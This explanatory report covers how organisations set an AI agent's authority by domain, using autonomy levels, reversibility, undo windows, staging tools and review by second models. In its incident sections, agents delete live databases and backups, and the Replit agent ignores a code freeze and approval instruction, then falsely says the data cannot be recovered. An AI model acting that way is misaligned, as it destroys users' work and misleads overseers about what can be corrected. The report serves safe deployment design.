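# Deciding How Much Authority an AI Agent Gets in Each Domain

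## What it means to give an AI agent authority

An AI agent is an AI system that can use tools to take actions such as running code, sending messages, changing records or making payments. Most current agents run on a large language model, which reads a request, works out a series of steps and calls tools to carry them out. A person can catch a mistake in an email drafted by a chatbot before sending it, but an agent with access to the mail server may send the email before anyone checks it. An organisation therefore has to decide on an agent's delegated authority, meaning what the agent may do on its behalf and how independently, before putting it to work.

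An AI agent's level of authority usually varies by domain, meaning a kind of work with its own tools, stakes and rules. An agent may act alone in one domain, need a person's approval in a second and have no access to a third. An allocation is the recorded decision about which level of authority the agent has, for which actions and in which domain.

No agreed definition separates agents from other software. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) points out that even the leading developers stress different properties. OpenAI's definition emphasizes accomplishing tasks independently for a user, while Anthropic's emphasizes language models that direct their own processes and use of tools. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, uses working criteria instead of a new definition. Among other things, a product had to have write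 access to a computer, choose its own tools and reliably make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions. Such systems can change things outside the conversation through steps that nobody specified.

### Action space and autonomy

An agent's authority consists of its action space and its autonomy. Its action space is the set of actions its tools and permissions make possible. Its autonomy is how far it decides and acts without human involvement. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), treats the two as separate axes and illustrates them with four versions of a software-engineering agent.

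An agent with a small action space and little autonomy can list the files in a directory but needs approval to open any of them. With more autonomy and the same action space, it can search and read any file to diagnose a fault, but it cannot write to files or reach outside systems. An agent with a large action space and little autonomy can browse the web and modify files, but a person approves each step or a fixed procedure dictates it. With more autonomy, that agent can browse, write code, run tests and deploy the result on its own.

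Different controls determine an agent's action space and its autonomy. Action space depends on which systems the agent's tools can reach (a sealed test environment, the company's own databases, outside services) and on whether the agent can write to them or only read. An agent that operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard has a very large action space, because it can do whatever a person at that machine could. Autonomy depends on whether the instructions prescribe every step or leave the plan to the agent, and on how often a person has to step in.

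An accounts-payable agent shows why both matter. Suppose a company's finance department uses one agent to handle bills from suppliers. It performs four kinds of action:

| Action | Access it needs | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Read invoices | Read access to the accounts mailbox | Nothing |
| Match invoices to orders | Read access to purchase orders and delivery records | Nothing outside the agent's own working notes |
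| Change a supplier's bank details | Write access to the supplier register | The destination of every later payment to that supplier |
| Send payments | Access to the bank's payment system | Money leaves the company's account |

The company can shrink the agent's action space by withholding the payment tool, or lower its autonomy by leaving the tool in place and requiring a clerk to release each payment.

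### How autonomy came to have levels

The practice of grading autonomy comes from research on remote-controlled machines. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how a person and a computer could share control of underwater vehicles and their manipulator arms. The report became known for its ten-level scale of automation. At the lowest level, the person does everything. Near the middle, the computer proposes an action and carries it out only if the person approves. One level higher, it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. At the highest level, the computer decides and acts without regard to the person.

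A single scale assigns one number to a machine that may be doing several things. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can then set a level of automation for each function. In accounts payable, the software might collect and compare invoices with no help, suggest which ones to pay, and leave the payment itself to a clerk. Parasuraman et al. also stressed that automation changes human work as well as replacing it, as when a clerk who used to enter payments now checks them.

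*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces this line of work through the levels of driving automation to the scale now most common for AI agents. That scale, from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), defines each level by the role left to the user. The paper shows how the levels differ by using the same model and the same request at each one. The model can browse the web, run code and write documents, and the user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

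| User's role | What the agent does with the request | How the user keeps control |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Suggests searches, summaries and code while the user plans and leads the work | The agent acts only when the user invokes it or approves |
| Collaborator | Drafts a plan and works on its share of the tasks alongside the user | The user edits the plan and can take over any task |
| Consultant | Plans and carries out the research, asking about direction and sources | The user comments, pauses the work and requests changes, but may have no means of taking over |
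| Approver | Works alone until it meets a login screen, a failure or a consequential step | The user supplies credentials and approves or rejects |
| Observer | Delivers a finished report with its own analysis and figures | The user can read the activity log and shut the agent off |

Other frameworks have quickly adopted the five roles. The TrustX framework uses them to rate risk, and Staufer and colleagues required at least the collaborator level for entry in their index. IMDA condenses them to four degrees of human involvement. In its examples, an agent that collaborates with a human needs approval before it makes a payment, while an agent whose human acts only as an approver needs approval only for payments above a predefined amount.

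In the original scale, Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever issues the request, human or AI, so an agent can sit at the approver level while another AI agent does the approving. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), which adapts the scale for regulated industries, names a human in its definitions of the other four levels but does not specify who approves at the approver level. An organisation that borrows the roles has to specify whether the approver is a person or another AI agent.

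### Where capability sets a ceiling

Feng and colleagues mainly argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from the agent's capability. A developer can keep the same level of supervision when the model improves, and can even require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action. A weak agent can run unattended if its task is simple enough. Their example is an agent that has only a calculator and processes large volumes of sums in the background.

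The claim holds without qualification in only one direction, because anyone can give an agent less autonomy than it could handle, but giving it more produces errors. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) build this asymmetry into a procedure for the oil company ExxonMobil. Reviewers grade a system's capability on a five-level scale, and the grade sets the most autonomy the company may allow. For example, a pattern-recognition model runs only when a person calls it, while an advanced coding agent may at most pursue a goal through many steps without supervision of each one. Within that limit, the company chooses a level based on risk, reversibility and its readiness to answer for the result. In the deployment they describe, it deliberately kept a highly capable data-engineering agent below its limit. They compare this to employment, where a person fully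 able to do a task may still need a manager's signature. They also criticize the five user roles for lacking a method to assess capability or reason about consequences.

Zheng and colleagues' ceiling is weak in that it applies to a system as a whole. They write that a less capable system may receive greater freedom within a tightly constrained scope, which fits poorly with a fixed ceiling. The calculator agent, for example, would score near the bottom for capability yet needs almost no supervision.

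*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) uses "autonomy" in nearly the opposite sense to Feng's. It defines autonomy as the most complex class of tasks that an agent completes from start to finish with acceptable reliability. This is a capability boundary that researchers measure and nobody chooses, and it depends on the task. The accounts-payable agent might match a one-page invoice to a single order almost without error but often fail on a part-delivery billed in two currencies.

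An agent's autonomy and capability are harder to measure separately than to define separately. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes a test in which the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, a standby user adds approvals, then consultation, then closer help until it passes. The help it needed determines its level. But the level alone does not show whether the agent needed help because its developer built it to stop and ask or because it could not do the work.

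### Why one level per agent is too coarse

No single level of authority suits everything the accounts-payable agent does. If a clerk had to approve every action, they would have to approve even the opening of each invoice, but if the agent always acted alone, it could redirect suppliers' payments without oversight.

Ranking agents by autonomy alone can put them in the wrong order of risk. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) sorts agents' actions into twelve classes, from reading and computing, through drafting, recommending and committing changes, to creating further agents or granting them credentials. Judged by its actions, a fully autonomous agent that can only read is a lower risk than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval, even though the assistant has far less autonomy.

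Several recent frameworks therefore set autonomy levels for units smaller than the whole agent, such as an action or a class of task. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) treats permission to take part in an action and autonomy in performing it as separate settings. Its autonomy levels are observing, recommending, acting after approval, acting alone within an action envelope, and delegating to other agents. An action envelope is a set of predefined limits within which the agent can act without asking. For the accounts-payable agent, it might cover payments below a certain sum to suppliers whose details have not changed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets autonomy for each class of task at the level where expected harm balances the cost of review.

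Dayos, an automation company based in Singapore, runs its internal IT help desk this way, according to a case study in IMDA's framework. One agent receives every ticket. It resolves about 60% of them, such as password resets and status inquiries, without an engineer. For another 30%, including failed connections between systems, it diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix, but an engineer must approve the fix before anything runs. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes and releases to live systems. The case study reports a saving of $121,000 a year in licence costs but gives no error rates, so it is stronger evidence that a company can operate such a split than that Dayos assigned tickets to the right groups. The boundary between the first and third groups looks unclear, since granting an access request, which is in the first group, can involve modifying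 permissions, which is in the third.

The workable approach is thus to decide authority for each class of actions in a domain. The same technical operation can carry different stakes in different domains, as when an agent overwrites a database record in a meeting calendar or in a supplier register. Finer divisions can make the scheme too complex, and Zheng and colleagues warn that reviewers will apply an overly complex scheme inconsistently or ignore it. Separate decisions can also miss combinations of actions. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* raises this problem for systems of several agents, which together can carry out actions that none of them could alone. It also arises with a single agent. Changing bank details and sending a payment may each look acceptable within their own limits, but doing one after the other can send a supplier's money to a stranger. An allocation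 of authority therefore has to cover such sequences as well as single actions.

### Who makes the decision

Feng and colleagues address developers, who choose the model, build the tools and determine whether the product can pause for approval. The organisation that deploys the agent decides which domains it enters and which systems it can reach. IMDA suggests that senior leaders define the permitted uses and data limits, product teams design and test the agent, and security teams set the minimum safeguards. A deployer can also restrict agents that a supplier built. The pharmaceutical company MSD, another of IMDA's cases, confines agents that come inside purchased software to that software's ecosystem by default.

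Users can tighten the limits, for instance by requiring approval for purchases above an amount they choose, but they should not be able to loosen them at will. IMDA's rule of thumb is that no user should give an agent permissions beyond the user's own. In some fields, such as medicine and road transport, regulators set the outer limits for everyone else. Feng and colleagues also propose independent bodies that certify the highest level at which an agent may operate.

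IMDA holds the deploying organisation and the agent's human overseers accountable for what the agent does, and Zheng and colleagues would limit an agent's autonomy to what the organisation is prepared to answer for. In the accounts-payable case, the vendor decides whether its product can stop for review before a payment, and the finance director decides whether to require that stop. A clerk may ask to see more payments than the director requires but cannot switch the stop off. If the vendor built no such stop for changes to bank details, the director can still withhold write access to the supplier register and leave those changes to staff.

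## How bad an error would be and whether it can be undone

A finance director deciding whether an agent must stop before making a payment needs to know how bad a wrong payment would be and whether the company could get the money back. Severity is the harm an action does if it turns out to be wrong. Reversibility is whether someone can undo its effects, and how much time, effort and money that would take. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, lists the two as separate properties of a task. Its examples of irreversible tasks are executing a trade, deleting a database and sending an email outside the organisation. Drafting an email and flagging a database entry are reversible.

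Severity and reversibility vary independently. If the accounts-payable agent sends a polite reminder to the wrong contact, nobody can recall it, but the mistake does little harm. If the agent deletes the supplier register, payments stop, but a tested backup might restore the register within an hour. A large payment to a fraudster is both severe and hard to reverse.

Reviewers should rate severity as if the error couldn't be undone, and then separately assess how much of the harm could be undone. Otherwise they may count a backup twice, first by lowering the severity rating and again by rating the action as reversible. The severity rating should reflect both the usual error and the worst plausible one. An agent's usual payment error might be paying a duplicate $200 invoice, while its worst might be sending a whole month's payments to altered bank details.

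### Reversing an action and reversing its consequences

An organisation can often undo an action without undoing its consequences. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. In the cases involving actual harm or a demonstrated attack, 83% of the operations overwrote or deleted something and 17% leaked secrets such as passwords and access keys. The owner of a deleted file can restore it from a copy. After a leak, the owner can replace the password so the old one stops working, but cannot take back anything a stranger has already read.

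Of the cases where the reports made clear whether recovery was possible, 40% were wholly or partly unrecoverable, 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to repair. People are more likely to post about a wiped drive than about a file they restored in a minute, so the 40% figure probably overstates how often ordinary errors are permanent.

Contracts and sales create obligations that remain even if the company deletes its record of them. If an agent accepts a supplier's quotation by mistake, a clerk can delete the order from the company's system in seconds, but the supplier may already have bought materials and may hold the company to the agreement. To get out of it, the company would then need to get the supplier's consent, make a payment or go through a legal dispute.

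Restoring a system does not undo the disruption caused while it was down. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental businesses. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* describes a 30-hour outage. Tom's Hardware reported that the cloud provider, Railway, later restored the data, apparently in full.

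### The undo window

Most actions are reversible only for a while. The undo window is the time after an action during which someone can still reverse its effects. An error is recoverable only if

*time to notice the error + time to carry out the reversal ≤ undo window.*

Suppose the accounts-payable agent schedules a payment at 10 a.m. and the bank releases it at 4 p.m. A clerk has six hours to cancel it for free, but one who checks the day's payments the next morning will find an error too late to do so. Moving the check to 3 p.m. makes the error recoverable, and so does moving the release to the following afternoon.

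The window usually closes in stages, as other people and systems act on what the agent did. A code commit, which is a recorded set of changes to a program, goes through much the same stages as a bank transfer:

| Stage | Bank transfer | Code commit |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | The payment is in a queue, and a clerk can cancel it | The commit is on the agent's own branch, and a developer can discard it |
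| Soon after release | The company's bank can ask the recipient's bank to return the money, with no guarantee | Colleagues have merged the commit, and a developer can add another that reverses it, after checking any later work that depends on it |
| After others have acted | The recipient has moved the money, and the company must negotiate or sue | The code has run on live systems, and reversing it does not repair the records it changed |

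An action's content can shorten the time available to undo it. If a commit contains a password, reversing the commit leaves the password in the project's history and in every copy that colleagues have downloaded. Other actions leave almost no time to undo them. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study of 177,436 agent tools, gives cryptocurrency transfers as an example of a tool that can cause immediate and irreversible financial damage.

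Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could determine the timing, and later in 10%. In 8%, the affected user never noticed, typically because an attacker had silently copied credentials. A short window for undoing the agent's actions would therefore have been long enough for most of these errors. But the sample includes only harm that somebody eventually reported, so it probably misses many errors that went unnoticed.

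### Building reversibility into a domain

Whether an action can be undone depends heavily on the systems around it, which an organisation can change. Several techniques keep an action from taking full effect at once. A staging area, for example, holds the agent's changes apart from the real records until someone accepts them. The accounts-payable agent could write a supplier's new bank details to a pending list, and payments would keep going to the old account until a clerk approved the change.

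With delayed execution, the system accepts an instruction, waits for a fixed period and then carries it out unless someone cancels it. New bank details might take effect after three days, which gives the company time to confirm them with the supplier through a contact it already had. Railway delayed some deletions by 48 hours, and extended the policy after the PocketOS incident.

Other techniques limit how far an error spreads. In a small first release, the agent applies a new invoice-matching rule to twenty invoices, and a clerk checks them before the agent applies the rule to the rest. An expiry date ends a change automatically unless someone renews it. This suits temporary discounts and access permissions, which people may forget to end. Expiry stops further harm but does not repair the harm already done.

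Backups and snapshots make it possible to return a system to an earlier state. A backup is a separate copy made on a schedule, so restoring it loses everything entered since the last copy. A snapshot records the state of a system at one moment, often by storing only the parts that later change, so it is quick and small enough to take before every risky step. Neither is a reliable safeguard if the agent can delete it. According to Computing, the call that deleted PocketOS's database also wiped the backups stored with it. Backups should therefore be kept where the agent can't change or delete them, and someone has to test that they can be restored.

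A compensating action offsets an earlier action without returning the system to its old state. Refunds, credit notes and correcting entries in a ledger are examples. They are useful when other people have kept working since the error, because restoring an old snapshot would erase that work too, but they may need the other party's cooperation.

#### GoEx: acting first and checking afterwards

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEx*, made undo the basis for letting an agent act before anyone checks its work. They argued that people find it easier to judge the result of an action than to judge the code that would produce it. Their program, GoEx, sits between a language model and the services the model uses. For databases it offers two methods:

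- **Reversal.** The model writes an operation and a second operation meant to cancel it. GoEx tries the pair on a small mock database before touching the real one.
- **Versioning.** GoEx holds the database transaction open, so the changes become permanent only when the user commits them.

Versioning guarantees that the old state can be restored, but other users may have to wait until the transaction closes. Undoing an action with an inverse operation lets them keep working, but only restores the old state if the model wrote the inverse correctly.

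For online services such as Slack, GoEx keeps a table of actions and their inverses. For a new action, it prompts the model for an inverse and records whether that inverse worked. Patil and colleagues reason that the model can therefore be wrong at most once. One failure may be tolerable for a chat message but not for a large payment. Developers who need a guarantee can fill in the table themselves and confine the agent to the actions it lists.

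When an action has no inverse, GoEx limits what the agent can reach, which the paper calls damage confinement. For example, a user might let the agent read email but not send it. The 2024 version used a crude test to choose which accounts to open, searching the user's request for the name of a service. The paper presents a design and doesn't report how often the model's inverses worked.

#### YoloFS: staging every change to a file

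YoloFS, which Zhong and colleagues built in response to their 290 reports, puts undo into the filesystem, the part of an operating system that stores and retrieves files. It works in four steps:

1. The agent runs a command. YoloFS writes every change to a separate store and leaves the original files alone, while the agent sees the files as if they had changed.
2. YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted.
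3. If something looks wrong, the agent returns to an earlier snapshot and tries another approach. YoloFS keeps a record of the abandoned attempt.
4. At the end of the session, the user reviews the remaining changes and commits or discards them. The agent cannot do either.

Staging cannot help once the agent has read a secret. YoloFS therefore pauses the agent when it tries to open a protected file and asks the user for permission. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS denies access.

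This design closes gaps that ordinary tools leave. Git, the usual system for tracking changes to code, records only chosen files inside one project, and it often leaves out the files that hold passwords. It also keeps its history in an ordinary folder that the agent can delete. Rolling back a whole filesystem covers more files but may discard the user's unrelated work.

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS with the coding agent Claude Code on 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly destroyed files, such as a code-checking command that deleted source files. The agent noticed and undid the damage in 8 tasks. In the other 3, it accepted the changes as normal, as when a deployment script deleted the source folder after copying it. Those changes were still in staging, where the user could reject them. Without YoloFS, the agent failed to prevent the damage in 10 of the 11 tasks. On 112 routine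 file tasks, YoloFS cut the average number of times the user had to step in from 0.9 to 0.4 per task, with about the same success rate.

These results are encouraging, but the conditions were easy. The 11 projects had between 10 and 41 lines of code, so a deleted file was easy to notice, but it might not be in a session that changes hundreds of files. Catching the agent's errors in the 3 tasks it misjudged also depends on a careful final review. In 80 of the 290 reports, the user had been approving actions automatically, and such a user might commit a long list of changes just as quickly.

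DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University lab, is extending the approach from files to whole computer environments with two open-source systems, StateFork and Waypoint. The lab reasons that after a few steps an agent's changes spread well beyond any one database.

#### Effects that no rollback reaches

A rollback cannot undo an effect that has left the system. A company can restore its mail server to yesterday's state, but any email it has already sent stays in the recipient's inbox. The same goes for payments, public posts, orders placed with other firms and data sent to an outside service. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an approver that runs each command in an isolated container and observes its effects before deciding whether to keep them. The container has no outbound network access because the approver could not roll back anything that got out.

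When an effect can't be undone, controls have to work before the agent acts. The company can delay a message, hold it for approval or withhold the tool that sends it. Later remedies, such as a correction or a refund, only reduce the harm.

### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with an AI coding agent from Replit. He had declared a freeze on changes and told the agent to get human approval before going ahead. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent nevertheless deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

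The agent then told Lemkin that he could not get the data back. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), the agent said that rollback did not cover databases and that it had destroyed every version. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* says the deletion happened without rollback, but Lemkin's posts contradict that.

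The means of recovery had existed for at least two months. *Replit App History* (Soto, 2025) explained in May that Replit's checkpoints saved the database along with the code, and that its database supplier typically kept the history for up to seven days. The technology site The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide also mentioned database changes in its description of rollback. If Lemkin had believed the agent until the history expired, the error could have become permanent. An agent's statement about whether its action can be undone is therefore poor evidence. The organisation should establish in advance which actions can be undone and write down the recovery steps where staff can find them.

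The case also shows why "deleting a database" does not belong on a fixed list of irreversible actions. The deletion was reversible on Replit because of how its database supplier stored history, but it might have been permanent elsewhere. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and reportedly erased a finished season and months of work.

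Replit's main remedy was to separate the development database, where the agent experiments, from the production database, which holds live data. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, also announced better rollback and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Replit now lets the agent access the production database only through a read-only copy. If a user removes a production database, Replit can recover it for seven days and then deletes it permanently.

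Despite this separation, the agent can still affect live data indirectly. If it changes the structure of the development database, for example by deleting a column, Replit makes the same change to the production database when the user publishes a new version of the application. Replit first flags changes that could remove data, offers a test on a temporary copy and waits for the user's approval, so protection at this stage depends on the preview and on how carefully the user checks it. If the user does not confirm that a column was renamed, the system drops the old column and its data.

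### The value of keeping options open

Economists have a general argument for treating irreversible actions more cautiously than their expected value alone would suggest. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when development is irreversible and people will later learn more about the value of preserving it. They showed that this caution is justified even for someone who does not dislike risk, because developing the area removes the chance to use that later knowledge. Economists call the value of keeping the choice open quasi-option value.

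A small example shows how it works. An agent proposes to delete old supplier records, which would save $2,000 in storage, $500 of it in the first year. There is a 10% chance that an auditor will ask for the records during that year, in which case having deleted them costs the company a net $10,000. Compared with keeping the records for good, the choices are worth:

- **Delete now, with no way back:** 0.9 × $2,000 − 0.1 × $10,000 = $800.
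- **Wait a year, then delete if no auditor has asked:** 0.9 × $1,500 = $1,350.
- **Delete now, with free restoration if an auditor asks:** 0.9 × $2,000 + 0.1 × $500 = $1,850.

Deleting the records immediately is worth $800, but waiting is worth $550 more. If the company can restore the records, it has no reason to wait. Reversibility therefore lets the company give the agent more freedom and also reduces the cost of errors.

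Waiting is worthwhile only if the company learns something in the meantime, so a three-day hold on new bank details is useless if nobody contacts the supplier. The delay must also cost little. If $1,200 of the storage saving fell in the first year, waiting would be worth $720, less than deleting immediately. Inaction can also be irreversible, as when a held payment misses a discount deadline or a struggling supplier goes out of business.

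### How much weight reversibility deserves

Reversibility is arguably the most important property of a domain, because nobody can predict all of an agent's errors, and a working undo can fix even the unexpected ones. Stein attributes incidents such as deleted databases and exposed patient records to agents having tools for irreversible actions. Such tools are becoming more relevant, because tools that change something outside the agent rose from 27% to 65% of tool use between November 2024 and February 2026, though many of those changes, such as edits to files, are reversible.

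Ranking actions by reversibility first would put many of them under the wrong level of control. A reminder sent to the wrong person, which nobody can recall, would be controlled more tightly than a change that halts all payments for an hour. An expected-loss calculation avoids this by weighing the likelihood of an error together with its severity and the harm that remains after recovery.

Small reversible errors can also add up. Suppose the accounts-payable agent files 10,000 invoices a month and puts 2% of them under the wrong budget code. A clerk can fix each one in fifteen minutes, but 200 corrections take 50 hours, and managers may make spending decisions from the wrong totals before the clerk finishes. Agents built on the same model may make the same mistake at the same time, as Stein warns, and many organisations could then need their repair staff at once.

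The work of undoing an agent's error may fall on someone who had no say in using the agent. If the agent wrongly rejects an invoice, the error is minor and fully reversible for the company, which can correct it with one click. But the supplier first has to notice that the money is missing, work out why and persuade someone to look, and it may have to borrow to pay its staff while it waits. An assessment of reversibility should include the time and losses of everyone who has to take part in the repair. Where those people are customers, patients or small suppliers, the agent should have less authority than the company's own losses would suggest.

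## Whether errors can be seen and checked

A company can reverse an agent's error only if somebody notices it in time. Two properties of a domain determine how likely that is. Observability is how much of an agent's actions and their effects people can see, and how soon. Verifiability is how easily and reliably something other than the agent can check a result.

### Actions, effects and correctness

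A reviewer may see what an agent did but not what resulted, and may see both without knowing whether the result is right. A log might show that the accounts-payable agent sent $4,000 to a supplier at 10:14, and the bank statement might show that the money arrived. To find out whether the company owed $4,000, a clerk has to compare the invoice with the order and the delivery record, and if the delivery record is wrong, someone has to count the boxes.

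A domain can be strong on one of these and weak on another. When an agent researches a market, the company can log every search and read the finished report, but an expert may have to repeat much of the work to judge the conclusions. When a contractor's agent writes a sorting program, the customer sees none of the steps but can run the program on thousands of lists and confirm that each comes out in order. When an agent emails customers, the company has the full text of every message but may never learn that a customer left because one of them was offensive.

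The log should come from the systems that carry out the actions, because an agent's own account can be wrong. Replit's agent, for example, wrongly said that its deletion was permanent. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish asking an agent for progress reports from inferring its progress from changes in shared files or databases. They consider the second method less precise, but it does not depend on accurate reports from the agent.

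Work becomes harder to observe when agents pass it to other agents. If the company's agent delegates to a supplier's agent, which delegates to a third, the company may see nothing of what the third one does. Tomašev and colleagues propose that each agent monitor the next one and send a signed report back up the chain. The signature proves who issued the report but not that the monitoring was any good, so they suggest that an outside body certify the monitoring process. For confidential work, they suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to show that a program ran correctly on some data without revealing the data. Such a proof could confirm that an agent added up a set of invoices correctly, but not that the invoices were genuine.

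### Splitting work until each part can be checked

Under a rule that Tomašev and colleagues call contract-first decomposition, a person or agent may delegate a task only if its outcome can be precisely verified. If the outcome is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the delegator splits the task and keeps splitting until every part can be verified with an available check, such as a formal proof or a unit test (a short program that tests one piece of code).

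The rule suits a monthly payment run. The company can check the total on each invoice by adding up its lines, the currency conversion by repeating it, and the payment date by comparing it with the supplier's terms.

Splitting a task into parts that can be checked works less well when success is a matter of judgement. Suppose a long-standing supplier complains about late payments and demands a $600 fee, and the agent has to write a reply that settles the dispute and keeps the supplier. The company can check several parts of this task. The ledger shows whether the payments were late, the contract shows whether the supplier may charge a fee, and a simple rule can block any offer above a set amount. But someone must still judge whether to pay a fee the company may not owe and whether the letter strikes the right tone. Smaller tests, such as whether the letter apologises and whether it is polite,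 do not settle the question of tone, because a letter can pass each one and still annoy the supplier. Two experienced managers might also disagree about the tone.

Tomašev and colleagues concede that people can disagree about subjective work even with a precise scoring guide, and that errors may be discovered long after the work is complete. They propose that the agent doing the work put up a deposit. The work counts as accepted unless the client challenges it within a set period. If the client does, a panel of human experts or AI agents can decide who gets the deposit. This settles who bears the loss, but it does not help if the supplier quietly takes its business elsewhere six months later.

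The rule is therefore more useful for finding which part of a task needs a person than for making every task verifiable. In the fee dispute, the agent can gather the facts and check the contract on its own, while a manager decides about the fee and reads the letter before it goes out.

Splitting a task also adds work, because each part needs its own specification and check. Tomašev and colleagues accept that for short, routine tasks this overhead can exceed the value of delegating. Correct parts can still combine into an error, as when two valid payments overdraw the account, so somebody still has to check the whole.

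### Why a second model is a weaker check than it looks

A common, inexpensive way to check an agent's work is to have a second model review it. If the accounts-payable agent makes an error on 5% of invoices and the reviewing model misses 10% of errors, undetected errors will remain on 0.5% of invoices, provided the two models fail independently. The same cases are usually difficult for both, so the actual rate is likely to be higher.

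Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a measure of this effect for AI systems that write, defend and test software. The coincident-failure ratio compares the rate at which errors actually escape with the rate that independence would predict:

*coincident-failure ratio = actual escape rate ÷ (author's error rate × checker's miss rate)*

The miss rate in the formula is measured on errors that someone planted independently of the agent. A ratio of 1 means that the agent and the reviewing model fail independently. At a ratio of 4, the reviewing model still catches 90% of planted errors but only 60% of the agent's own, so errors escape on 2% of invoices instead of 0.5%. The ratio can't exceed 10 in this example, because at 10 the reviewing model would miss every error the agent makes.

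Differences in difficulty alone can make the escape rate four times what the agent's and reviewer's overall rates would predict. Suppose one invoice in five is hard, perhaps because it covers a part-delivery in two currencies. The agent gets a quarter of the hard invoices wrong and none of the others, so its overall error rate is 5%. The reviewer misses 40% of errors planted in hard invoices and 2.5% of those planted in easy ones, which averages to 10% across all invoices. Multiplying the two overall rates predicts an escape rate of 0.5%. But all of the agent's real errors are in the hard invoices, so the actual escape rate is 20% × 25% × 40% = 2%.

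Ghanem takes the general form from a 1985 model by Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee. If *b* is the author's chance of an error on a given case and *t* is the checker's chance of missing it, then

*escape rate = average of b × average of t + covariance of b and t.*

The covariance is positive when the same cases are hard for both. Here it is 1.5 percentage points, three times the 0.5% that independence predicts. Ghanem argues that using related models for both jobs raises it further, because a model tends to rate the kinds of mistakes it makes as normal. Buying the checker from another vendor may not solve this, since vendors train their models on much of the same public material.

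Ghanem proposes the ratio and a way to measure it but ran no experiment. Two of the studies the argument draws on measured how often AI-written programs fail together. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers separately wrote the same missile-defence program, and their versions often failed on the same inputs. In the new experiment, five coding-agent systems running a total of 23 models wrote the program in three languages. The researchers kept the 48 versions that passed 200 acceptance tests and ran them on a million random inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent.

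Of the 48 versions, 21 failed at least once, which gives 210 possible pairs of failing versions. In 121 of those pairs, both versions failed on exactly the same inputs, and 87 of the 121 pairs were of versions from different agent systems. Many versions made the same geometrical mistake when checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. They calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them.

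*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming problems, leaving out those that nearly every model solved or failed. On average, 65.9% of pairs of solutions failed on the same tests significantly more often than expected by chance. The figure was 71.8% for unusual inputs, such as the largest size a problem allows. A majority vote among five solutions raised reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. That share fell to 24% when all five solutions came from the same model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, so telling a model to act as a strict reviewer of its own work probably does little to make its review independent.

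Both studies also found that several models are better than one. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, voting among three versions cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But both studies measured authors failing together, and checking is a different task. Checking a finished answer may be easier than producing one, or the author's confident explanation may mislead the checker. The figure of 3.7, calculated from 429 and 115, is therefore not a coincident-failure ratio for a reviewer. Ghanem cites work closer to reviewing, by Goel and colleagues, which found that models acting as judges favoured models similar to themselves.

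An organisation can measure the ratio for its own pair of models. A clerk plants known errors in a batch of invoices and counts how many the reviewer misses. Someone then checks a sample of the agent's real work by hand and counts the errors the reviewer missed there. Ghanem recommends measuring the ratio separately for each type of error, and again whenever either model changes. The sample has to be large. In the example, 1,000 invoices would contain about 50 errors, and the reviewer would miss about 20 of them, which would only narrow the ratio to between roughly 3 and 5.

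A checker with a low ratio can still be bad. A reviewer that misses 90% of all errors, whoever made them, has a ratio of 1 but lets errors through on 4.5% of invoices, more than twice as many as the reviewer with a ratio of 4. Decisions about an agent's authority should therefore be based on the escape rate. The ratio measures how far off an estimate from separate tests of the two models would be.

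### Tests, type checkers and proofs

Some checks do not rely on a model's judgement, so they do not share its blind spots. They apply fixed rules to the work, and each covers only certain properties:

| Check | What it establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Test | The program gives the expected result on the inputs in the test | The result on any other input, or the expected result itself |
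| Type checker | The program does not use one kind of data where it needs another, such as a date in place of an amount | The amount may be the wrong amount |
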